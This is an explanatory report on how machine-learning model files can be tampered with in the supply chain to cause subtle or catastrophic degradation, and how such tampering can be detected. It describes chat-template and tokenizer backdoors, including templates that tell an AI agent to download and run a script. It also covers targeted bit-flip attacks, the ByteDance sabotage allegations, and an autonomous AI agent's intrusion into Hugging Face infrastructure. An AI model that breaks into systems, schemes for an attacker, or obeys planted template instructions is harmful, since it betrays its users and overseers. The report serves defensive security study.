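# Tampering with machine-learning models in the supply chain: how small performance losses arise, why they are missed, and how to detect them

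## What a model artifact is and what tampering can do to it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data. After its developer trains it, the resulting files are copied to the servers and devices that run it. The people and organisations that handle the files along the way make up the model's supply chain, and any of them can alter or replace a file. Tampering means deliberately altering or replacing the files, or the system that runs them, without authorisation.

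Tampering can stop a model from working, or it can reduce its accuracy by only one or two percentage points. *Model Manipulation*, a short threat description from the US research organisation RAND, compares altering a model with altering the source code of ordinary software. It warns that the resulting misbehaviour can be silent and difficult to detect, and rates the attack as only moderately hard to carry out.

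### The files that make up a model

The weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model computes. A toy spam filter might have two weights, 2.0 for the word "prize" and −1.5 for the word "invoice". A message with both words scores 0.5, and the filter blocks anything above zero. If someone lowers the first weight to 1.4, the same message scores −0.1 and gets through. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions of weights, and nobody can tell whether a weight is right just by looking at it.

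A model artifact is the full set of files used to run a model: the weights, a configuration, a tokenizer, a chat template and any adapters, which are small files of extra weights that fit a trained model to a particular task. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that anyone who downloads these files has to trust all of them, but that security researchers have looked almost exclusively at the weights. Changing the configuration, tokenizer or chat template can alter the model's behavior even if the weights stay the same.

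The configuration holds settings needed to load the model, such as the number of layers in the network. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, many configuration files also contain an entry that lets the loading software fetch files from elsewhere. According to *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an attacker who edits that entry can send users to a malicious model in another repository. The genuine weights may remain unchanged while a different model runs.

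The tokenizer converts text into the numbers that a language model processes, and converts the model's output back into text. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives the example of the instruction "deny all unauthorized users". After a change to one entry in the tokenizer file, the model receives the number for "allow" where the user typed "deny". Tampering can also affect the output, so that the model correctly produces the number for "deny" but the user sees "allow". An investigator whose logs contain only the text may never see what went wrong. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, notes that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, does not rebuild the tokenizer's vocabulary. Every model derived from a tampered one therefore inherits the change.

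The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into one continuous sequence, with markers to show who is speaking. Different models need different markers. *Chat templates*, in Hugging Face's software documentation, shows two models fine-tuned from the same base that need different formats; either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. An earlier Hugging Face post, *Chat Templates* (2023), warned of "severe, silent performance degradation" from mismatched formats. The damage can also be much milder. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka observes in *why prompt templates matter* that a model can still answer under the wrong format, especially when the request is simple. He lists "smaller but repeatable" changes in quality as a possible symptom when only the spacing is off, so even a stray line break in the template file might have an effect.

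### From training to the factory floor

A manufacturer might want to use a language model with seven billion weights to sort fault reports from its machines. The developer trains the model over some weeks and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment in training. The checkpoint that passes the final tests becomes the reference model, together with its accompanying files. This is the exact version the developer approved, and anyone can compare another copy against it.

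An engineer then converts the files into a format that other people's software can read and uploads them to a hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. Someone else downloads them and quantizes the model, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits per weight, only sixteen values are available, so a weight of 0.7312 might become 0.75. The model shrinks from about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 3.5 at 4 bits, which fits on far cheaper hardware. The person who quantized the model uploads the smaller version under their own name. The manufacturer downloads it and loads it on a server, or a technician installs it on a device next to the production line, where it may stay for years.

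Companies that train models typically release them at full precision, as Fogel and colleagues describe, and leave most of the quantized files that people deploy to volunteers and other third parties. Most of those files use GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Many users treat a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

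These steps can reduce a model's quality even without an attacker. In *GGUF files have tokenizer issues*, the user JohannesGaessler reported that the files in one repository lacked a tokenizer setting. The loading software printed a warning in capitals that output quality would suffer, then continued with a default. In a later forum thread, *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!*, a user got an error during the conversion itself, which is a better time to discover the problem. Anyone who suspects tampering also has to rule out such accidents.

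### Accuracy, benchmarks, hashes and signatures

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. If a model sends 85 of 100 fault reports to the right department, its accuracy is 85%. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring method, so that different people can compare models. The manufacturer could make a private benchmark from 1,000 old fault reports, each labelled with the correct department. If the reference model gets 850 right and the copy on the factory device gets 835, the copy's accuracy is 1.5 percentage points lower.

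A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", which differs by a single bit, the string begins 185f8db3. The method works the same way on 14 gigabytes of weights. If two files have the same hash, they are identical for all practical purposes. A hash does not measure performance, so it cannot show whether a model is good or how much worse an altered file performs. Legitimate quantization also changes the hash, so the manufacturer cannot expect its 4-bit file to match the original's.

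A bare hash is also weak because an attacker who swaps the file can often swap the published hash too. A cryptographic signature addresses this by showing that a named key holder vouches for a given hash. The developer signs the hash of the reference model with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but an attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file. Software publishers already sign their software this way, and *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that publishers of open models do the same. A signature on the weights alone would not detect any of the tokenizer and template changes described above, so Divyanshu recommends protecting the entire package.

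### Three outcomes of tampering

The first table column below lists the reference model and three tampered copies. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Copy of the model | Correct answers to 1,000 ordinary questions | What users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 850 | Normal service |
| Copy with an obvious failure | 20 | Nonsense, at once |
| Copy with subtle degradation | 835 | Probably nothing |
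| Copy with a backdoor | 850 | Nothing, until the trigger appears |

An obvious failure is a performance loss so large that any user or basic test would catch it. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) gives an example in which a tampered token (one entry in the vocabulary) enters a model along with parts of another model's tokenizer. Given an ordinary question, the attacked model repeated that token for its entire 256-token reply, while the unattacked version gave a fluent answer on the topic. The model that supplied the token had still passed its own checks.

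Subtle degradation is a loss small enough to pass for ordinary variation. *When Tokenizers Drift*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes one form of it, in which a team downloads a model with a modified tokenizer and the model runs normally, but costs and performance gradually turn out worse than they should be. Bugs and attacks can both cause this, with the same effect on costs. From here on, this report covers subtle degradation.

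A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on an input the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a specific sequence. In BadNets, the best-known early demonstration, an image-recognition model did well on its test data but misread a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark. A backdoor can also be planted in a model's chat template. Fogel and colleagues did this with eighteen language models and found that factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, with no measured loss when it was absent.

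That result shows why an accuracy test, which averages over many ordinary questions, is poorly suited to finding a backdoor. If one question in a million contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 questions has about a one in a thousand chance of including it, and a single wrong answer would barely change the score. Prompts that merely resemble the trigger do not help either. In one backdoored model examined in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a fixed deployment marker at the start of a prompt set off a stream of hostile text, but prompts about deployment without the exact marker did not.

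People who test for backdoors therefore look for the trigger. A scanner from Microsoft is designed to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, pick out strings that recur in them, and rank these strings by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five. More importantly, a model that has only become 1.5 points worse has no trigger to find, so even a scanner that worked perfectly could pass it.

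The two kinds of test can interfere with each other. TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, asked research teams to detect backdoors in thousands of models, about half of which contained one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call ordinary misclassification and overall accuracy "significant confounders" in that work. A network that keeps getting one category wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. The evaluators made their models as accurate as they could so that the detectors would not simply pick up mistakes. Someone testing for subtle degradation has to measure the mistakes that the evaluators tried to remove.

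### Sabotage and subversion

Tampering can also be classified by what the attacker wants. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out this distinction in a newsletter post and then developed it with Onni Aarne in a longer report, *AI Integrity* (2026). The report defines model sabotage as degrading a model's capabilities or performance, which includes making it waste computing power. Model subversion means embedding malicious behaviour so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. Examples include backdoors, a systematic political slant, and what the report calls secret loyalties, where a model would scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger.

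Careful sabotage would look like subtle degradation, but not all subtle degradation is sabotage. A hosting company may secretly serve a cheaper model than the one it promised only to save money, and its customers still lose accuracy. An attacker can also sabotage a model with a backdoor that makes it give wrong answers on one chosen subject.

Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is relatively easy to detect through benchmarks and performance monitoring. They also think states are unlikely to invest much in it at current levels of AI capability, but they expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons development. They argue that zeroed weights are easy to spot and that adding random noise to the weights sharply raises the loss, the measure of error that developers log for each checkpoint.

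The argument about noise is sound for a developer who has those logs and faces a sharp rise. It is much weaker for the manufacturer with a quantized download, who has no such record, and weaker still if the attacker settles for a loss of one point. Banerjee himself writes in a footnote that some attacks can hurt real-world performance without hurting benchmark scores, and he would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the checks. His historical example is Stuxnet, malware that subtly altered how Iranian centrifuges ran while their operators saw normal readings. If an attacker swaps the weights outright, Banerjee recommends regularly checking the deployed files against a reference hash, which works only if someone recorded the hash beforehand.

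## Where a model can be altered or swapped, and what has happened so far

To protect a model, its owner first needs to know who can change it. The owner can keep a chain of custody for the model files, as police do for evidence, recording everyone who has handled them. The table below follows the factory's model from training to the production line. For each place where the files are stored or change hands, it lists who can write to them (change, replace or delete them), which copies a change would reach, and what trace it would normally leave.

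A checkpoint store is the shared storage where training jobs save their checkpoints. A download cache is the local folder where loading software keeps models it has already fetched. A container image is a package of software, often including the model, that a company can use to start any number of identical servers. A factory programming station is the computer that copies software onto each device before the device goes into service. A serving fleet is the group of servers that answer users' requests.

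| Place | Who can write to it | What a change there affects | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Researchers, interns, infrastructure engineers | Every training run that uses the altered code, data or shared weights | Code history and logins; a direct edit to installed software may leave only a file date |
| Checkpoint store | Training jobs, storage administrators | The reference model itself, if the change comes before approval; otherwise every later copy | Access log, and old versions if the store keeps them |
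| Conversion job | Whoever runs it, and the maintainers of the conversion tool | The converted file and everything made from it | A job log at a company; often nothing when a volunteer converts at home |
| Hub | The account's owner and team, anyone with a stolen access token, hub staff | Every later download | Public, dated history of uploads |
| Download cache | Any user or program with write permission on that machine or shared disk | Everything that loads the model from there | Usually only a file date |
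| Container image | Build engineers, the automatic build system, administrators of the image store | Every server started from the image | Build log and image hash; a version label can move to a new image without notice |
| Factory programming station | Technicians, outside installers, contract manufacturers | Every device programmed afterwards | Station log, if anyone keeps one; the device may report only a version number |
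| Serving fleet | Operations staff, the hosting company | All users, or only those whose requests reach an altered server | Deployment log, which customers cannot normally see |

A change made before the developer approves the model is the hardest to catch by comparing hashes. The developer tests the altered weights, finds them good enough and records their hash, so every exact copy of the altered model matches the record. Comparing hashes does reveal changes made after approval, provided that the user received the recorded hash by a different route from the file.

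Changes made late in the supply chain reach fewer users, which can make them harder to notice. If one server in a fleet of 40 runs a copy that is 20 percentage points less accurate, the fleet's average accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

The second column should list everyone who has working access, whether or not they are authorized. One company in Beijing moved a department's data to a new cluster and told the staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one, which they all acknowledged. In September 2024 an engineer from that department, named Wang, logged in to the old cluster with his existing password and deleted another department's models and training data, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

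### Who gains from a small loss

An obvious failure causes errors faster, but a small loss in accuracy can last much longer and cause more errors in total. Suppose the factory sorts 1,000 fault reports a day. In the invented figures used earlier, the copy with an obvious failure gets 830 more of them wrong than the reference model, and the staff restore a backup by the next morning. The copy that is 1.5 points worse gets only 15 more wrong each day, but after eight weeks it has caused more errors than the obvious failure did. After a year it has caused about 5,500 extra errors.

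A breakdown also prompts an investigation, while a 1.5-point drop in a model's accuracy gives staff much less reason to look for a cause. Wang's deletion command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed it, traced it to his computer and stopped it. It affected about 89 terabytes of data and halted the other department's projects. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026.

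A state might want to waste an opponent's time. Engineers at a weapons laboratory would reinstall software that crashed, but if it ran normally and gave slightly wrong answers, they might spend months correcting a sound design. A commercial rival could gain from a much briefer effect. If two vendors competing for the factory's contract are a point apart on its private benchmark, a small performance loss in the copy the factory tests could decide which vendor wins.

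An insider with a grudge has another reason to limit the damage, because being caught could end the job and the access that comes with it. A colleague's project that keeps underperforming looks like the colleague's own failure. A supplier who secretly serves a cheaper model than the one promised saves money only as long as the customer keeps paying for the service.

### The ByteDance intern

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly degrading a model's weights in a supply chain. The closest case is an allegation from inside ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and some parts of it are much better supported than others.

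ByteDance confirmed on 19 October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with the training of AI models, according to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024). The article's headline put the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance called online rumours of losses on that scale seriously exaggerated. It later sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. The company claimed that he tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It maintained that its official projects and other business had not suffered.

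The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling that Bloomberg reviewed, as reported in ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

The most detailed account of the dispute is Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026). In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian said he had used a script written by ChatGPT to stop or stall one other intern's jobs, about five times in roughly ten days. He said this intern had been shutting down colleagues' work, and denied ever touching anyone else's experiments. Less than 13 hours later, a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters appeared online, naming five former colleagues as witnesses. They describe almost five months of sabotage, beginning in March 2024.

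The first alleged target was LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Tian supplied its text features, which came from T5, a language model that turns a written description into numbers an image generator can use. According to the statement, Tian submitted code that mixed random noise into T5's weights while leaving their overall scale unchanged. LlamaGen trained badly until its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of T5 from Hugging Face, but nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

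If the colleagues are right, this was quiet degradation in a very short supply chain, in which a model went from a public hub through one person to a colleague's project. It's less clear which check would have caught it, because comparing hashes would reveal noise in the stored file but miss noise that the code added after loading it. The episode also suggests that the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried such tampering, since a team that fixes a bad model by downloading it again has no reason to report an incident.

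The alleged sabotage of Goku, a much larger video project, had obvious effects. At first, training broke off every day or two, and later it could not run for even two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause. The colleagues say that Tian disguised the attacks as random faults, that the logs showed normal values while training was going wrong, and that he reset the dates on altered files. They also say he attended the meetings about the problem and adjusted his code to evade the search.

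Faults of this kind are so common that tampering could easily be mistaken for one. Huxiu cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

The statement also alleges a substitution. For months, Tian's colleagues tested what they took to be the image generator he was training. They now say it was PixArt, an open-source model, with the word "City" silently added to every request. Testers had wondered why the outlines of buildings kept appearing in the background. The engineers who installed the program couldn't see its inner workings. If this is true, a complete swap went undetected despite regular use by specialists, including project leaders who tried the model themselves. The substitute was better than the model it replaced, so nobody was complaining about quality.

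For *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the Chinese news site ifeng looked into three of the colleagues named as witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on Goku. That helps to show who they are but doesn't confirm their account. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that the technical timeline comes from one side, and that Tian had not formally responded to the new material. Reports of the ruling mention no finding about the T5 weights, and the noise in them remains an allegation, although a specific one from named people. The case does establish, on Tian's own admission, that an intern with ordinary access could disrupt a colleague's training runs.

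### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company saw "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). Its claim about its own container images and published software packages is stronger, because it verified that they were clean.

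The finding about models is supported by some evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's action log, where an attempt to overwrite a public model would presumably have appeared. But investigators can find only what the log recorded. The company published its disclosure within days of detecting the intrusion, while it was still working out whether the attacker had reached partner or customer data. The finding covers only public models, so it gives companies no information about their private ones.

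Comparing the public files with hashes recorded before the intrusion would provide much better evidence, but the disclosure doesn't describe such a comparison. A manufacturer that recorded its model's hash in June could download the model again and check whether that file had changed. If it first downloaded the model in August, it would need a hash from the developer or have to rely on Hugging Face's word. A finding that no files were altered in July also wouldn't rule out that a file was already bad when its owner uploaded it in May.

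The incident confirms that outsiders can obtain working credentials inside the largest model hub. The disclosure does not address whether any of those credentials would have allowed changes to public models.

### Five malicious repositories

On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. There may be fewer victims than the title suggests, because one person can download a file several times.

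The harm came from malware. In the largest campaign, an attacker hid a Windows program inside two model files. The program would give the attacker remote control of the user's computer, and the chat templates made the models ask users to run a command that would start it. A second attacker altered templates so that a trigger phrase would direct an AI agent to download and run a script. This attack resembles the template backdoors Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. None of the harm depended on making the models less accurate, and Düzgün's clean-up tool can remove the additions without changing the weights.

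In the larger campaign, the attacker uploaded the models first and rewrote the templates days later, so even a careful user who read the template on the day of the upload would not have seen the added instruction. Approving a repository by name is therefore unsafe, and the approval has to apply to one exact version of the files.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. All five held GGUF files, as did roughly 180,000 repositories in April, so the rate among GGUF repositories is closer to one in 36,000. Both rates cover only malware, because the scanner looked for hidden data and suspicious templates. Like a backdoor scanner, it would not flag a model whose weights were only slightly worse.

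The attackers controlled the files, so they could also have degraded the weights, but they had little reason to. Most criminals gain nothing from making a stranger's chatbot slightly less accurate, whereas control of the stranger's computer is worth money. Quiet degradation makes more sense for an attacker targeting a particular victim.

### fast16

The clearest precedent for an attacker of that kind comes from outside machine learning. The malware fast16, which dates from about 2005, altered the results of engineering simulations. It had no public explanation until April 2026, when researchers at the security company SentinelOne concluded in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) that its purpose was to introduce "small but systematic errors" into calculations about the physical world.

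Other analysts have since examined the code and agree on the main point. SentinelLABS had named three programs as likely targets. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and added a fourth, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate crashes and explosions. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) reconstructed the function that falsifies the results and found that it leaves some values alone and replaces others with artificial ones. Its author was less certain about the target software and could not identify the physical process being simulated. Symantec later identified it and concluded that the malware was almost certainly meant to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

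fast16 interfered only with simulations of high-explosive detonations, and only once they reached a certain stage. Then it made the pressure in the simulated core look lower than it was. An engineer who checked the same software on a car crash would have got the right answer. Ordinary test questions miss a backdoor for the same reason.

Some of the errors were large. In one version that Symantec describes, the malware reduces results by a percentage that starts at zero and rises linearly towards 99%. In Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright says that engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual in a reduction of 1 to 5%. The reduction in Symantec's example passes 5% about a twentieth of the way along.

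Symantec thinks experts might have noticed inconsistencies. It also notes that the attackers seem to have added support for an older version of the simulation software after supporting a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to the older version to try to fix the problem, and the attackers may then have targeted that version too. As in the colleagues' account of Goku, the engineers may have seen that something was wrong without finding the cause.

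The operation is much less well documented than the code. Albright is confident that the target was Iran, though he can't exclude other countries. The malware's name appears in a leaked list with instructions for US National Security Agency operators to leave it alone, which suggests that the United States or an ally made it. No one has publicly identified a victim's machine or a design that failed because of it. SentinelLABS dates the malware to at least five years before Stuxnet, while Zetter Zero Day treats the two as contemporaries because work on Stuxnet was already under way in 2005.

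fast16 is therefore a sound precedent for what a capable attacker would try to build, and a poor one for how well it works. Albright thinks the effect would have been to "waste time, resources, and lower the overall morale" of the programme. The choice of target also fits Banerjee and Aarne's expectation that states will take more interest in sabotaging AI once it becomes central to weapons development.

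SentinelLABS notes that checking the calculations on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. Whoever wrote fast16 seems to have anticipated this, because the malware spread to other computers on the same network, and an engineer who repeated the simulation on the next machine would probably have got the same wrong answer. The factory could make a similar mistake by comparing two devices that loaded their model files from the same altered cache. Their results would match, so the copy used for comparison has to be obtained without going through that cache.

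## How changes to weights cause small or large losses

Whoever wrote fast16 could set the size of the error in advance, because the malware reduced a known pressure by a known percentage. The effect of changing a model's weights is much harder to predict. Altering one bit among billions may leave every answer unchanged or make a language model produce nonsense. The outcome depends largely on how the file stores its numbers and which number contains the bit.

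### How a file stores a weight

Many language models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign. Eight bits give the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven give the fraction, which sets the exact value at that scale:

weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The weight 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its sign bit is 0, its stored exponent is 126 and its fraction is 0.5. The table shows what the weight becomes when a single bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

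| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000001 | 0.754 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 1000000 | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 1000000 | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 1000000 | about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 1000000 | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

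*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much flipping a single bit can change a weight. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by at most half its size, and a sign flip changes it by exactly twice its size. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, so the model loses at most that weight's contribution. An exponent flip from 0 to 1 can be disastrous. The highest exponent bit is 0 for every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical model, and flipping it makes the weight extremely large or infinite.

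Measurements fit this pattern. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports tests in float16, a format with fewer exponent bits, with errors in the model's calculations instead of its stored weights. The language model Phi scored 62.79% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, when the error hit the highest exponent bit, and between 80.46% and 92.89% when it hit other positions. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports that the few bit flips its detector missed were mostly in the lowest bits and made no meaningful difference to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

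Quantized models often store weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a shared step size. With a step size of 0.01, the weight 0.75 is stored as 75. Flipping the highest bit changes 75 to −53, so the weight becomes −0.53. That is a large error, but no flip can push the weight outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27. This format therefore prevents the most destructive flips, as long as the attacker can't also change the step size.

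### Why most changes do so little

A neural network has far more weights than it needs for any one answer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs of about 1, and its weights are about 0.03 in size and positive or negative at random. The sum will typically be about 1 or −1. Reversing the sign of one weight changes the sum by only 0.06. But if one weight becomes 10³⁸, the sum also becomes about 10³⁸, and the other 999 weights have almost no effect on it.

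Many small errors don't change the model's answer, because the last step of the calculation picks whichever answer has the highest score. If the factory's model scores a fault report at 7 for "electrical" and 2 for "hydraulic", a shift of 0.3 makes no difference. If the scores are 4.1 and 3.9, the same shift could send the report to the wrong department. A small change to the weights therefore reduces accuracy mainly where the top scores are close.

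This tolerance has limits. Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019), in *MimosaNet*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. Adding random noise of 5% to its weights lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. They then rebuilt the network so that it gave the same answers but depended on large values cancelling each other out. Noise of less than 1% now cut its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Two models with identical benchmark scores can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy from the same change.

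Weights within one model also differ in how much they matter. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the model's error rises or falls as that weight changes. If the gradient is 0.02, raising the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.002. Training adjusts the weights until most gradients are close to zero, so in a finished model the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes, matters more. With g for the gradient, h for the curvature and Δw for the change in the weight:

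change in loss ≈ g × Δw + ½ × h × (Δw)²

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) applies this approximation to sign flips. For a hypothetical weight of 0.75 with a gradient of zero and a curvature of 0.1, flipping the sign adds about 0.11 to the loss. Deleting the weight adds about 0.03, a quarter as much. The rounding error in the earlier quantization example, from 0.7312 to 0.75, adds about 0.00002. Quantization changes nearly every weight but is tolerable because each error is so small.

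The formula is reliable only for small changes. In *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) point out that a gradient describes the loss only near a weight's current value, but flipping one bit can change the weight enormously. Flips also interact, so an attacker can't simply add up their individual effects. In one image model that Galil and colleagues tested, two chosen flips removed 81% of the accuracy, and adding a third reduced the damage to 47%.

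### Chosen flips and random flips

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) gave the classic demonstration in *Bit-Flip Attack*. They tested ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights occupy 93 million bits, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Flipping 13 bits chosen for their effect lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%.

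This contrast depends on the 8-bit format, though people often cite it as if it held for every model. When Rakin and colleagues stored the same network in floating point, the family of formats that includes bfloat16, a single random flip of a weight's highest exponent bit was enough to break it. Other networks survive more of these flips. Levy and colleagues flipped 15 such bits at random in a VGG image model and found an average relative loss of 13%, with a standard deviation of 31%. Those figures are roughly what we would expect if two of the 15 runs had collapsed and the other 13 had lost nothing, so hardly any run may have had a loss close to the average.

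Ko and colleagues found a similar split when they flipped bits at random throughout three bfloat16 models, with 100 trials at each error rate. The two language models broke at error rates two to three orders of magnitude lower than the image model. Ko and colleagues suggest that the design of language models amplifies errors, but size alone could explain much of the gap, since a larger model has more flips at the same error rate. The most dangerous flips are those in the highest exponent bit. Each weight has one such bit, so the expected number of these flips is the number of weights multiplied by the error rate.

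| Model | Weights | Error rate per bit | Expected flips of a highest exponent bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 26 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.3 | Most runs fairly accurate, some near zero |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 26 million | 1 in 10 million | 3 | Most runs near zero |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | Some runs collapse |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | Most runs collapse |
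| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | Noticeable loss |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | All runs at chance |

In all three models, widespread collapse begins at around one to three expected bit flips. The estimate is rough because the experiment also flipped bits in the models' intermediate results.

Language models with 8-bit weights can withstand far more random damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, each of which flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits, or roughly 200,000 bits. Most trials stayed close to the normal perplexity, but 26 of them (5.2%) passed 100, the threshold for catastrophic failure, and the worst reached 6,442. An attacker who flips bits at random would usually achieve little, but would occasionally ruin the model even in this format.

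### Sign flips in language models

Galil and colleagues extended the comparison of chosen and random flips to language models that reason step by step. They tested the models on 50 mathematics questions, so each question accounts for two percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Before | After chosen sign flips | After random sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 70% (27 flips) |
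| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4% (4 flips) | 80% (100 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 0% (17 flips) | 92% (100 flips) |

The collapses are beyond doubt. After two flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B just repeated an offer to help with the solution. The small losses in the last column are much less certain. Nemotron answered one fewer of the 50 questions correctly, which could easily be chance, and even Qwen3-30B-A3B answered only four fewer correctly.

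The same experiments confirm that flipping exponent bits does more damage than flipping sign bits. One random flip of a highest exponent bit reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%. *SBFA* (2025) notes that such flips can also produce infinite or invalid numbers that stop the program with an error. Its attack avoided this by keeping the altered weight within its layer's normal range, and a single flip still brought language models close to random guessing. A check only for implausibly large weights would therefore miss some catastrophic changes.

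### Fluent text with wrong answers

Most of these collapses produce gibberish that any user would notice. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for flips that would make a language model's answers wrong but keep its text readable. In their main example, 50 flips in an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. Another AI model, GPT-4o, rated how natural the text sounded at 66.0 out of 100 before the flips and 63.0 after. An earlier attack with the same number of flips reduced both scores to zero.

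The claim of fluency needs some qualification. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be lenient and to ignore whether the text was correct, logical or coherent. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.5 to 60.4, so a monitor that tracked it could have detected the change. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the naturalness rating fell much further, from 91.2 to 60.8.

The damaged Llama model's sample answers also vary in how obviously wrong they are. When asked for the world's tallest mountain, the model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii. When asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was looking for a simple answer, perhaps 0.7C or 1.2C. A user might take the first answer for an ordinary AI error, but probably not the second.

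The experiment shows that readable text is poor evidence that a model is undamaged. The degradation was not subtle, though, because almost any accuracy test would detect a 58-point fall.

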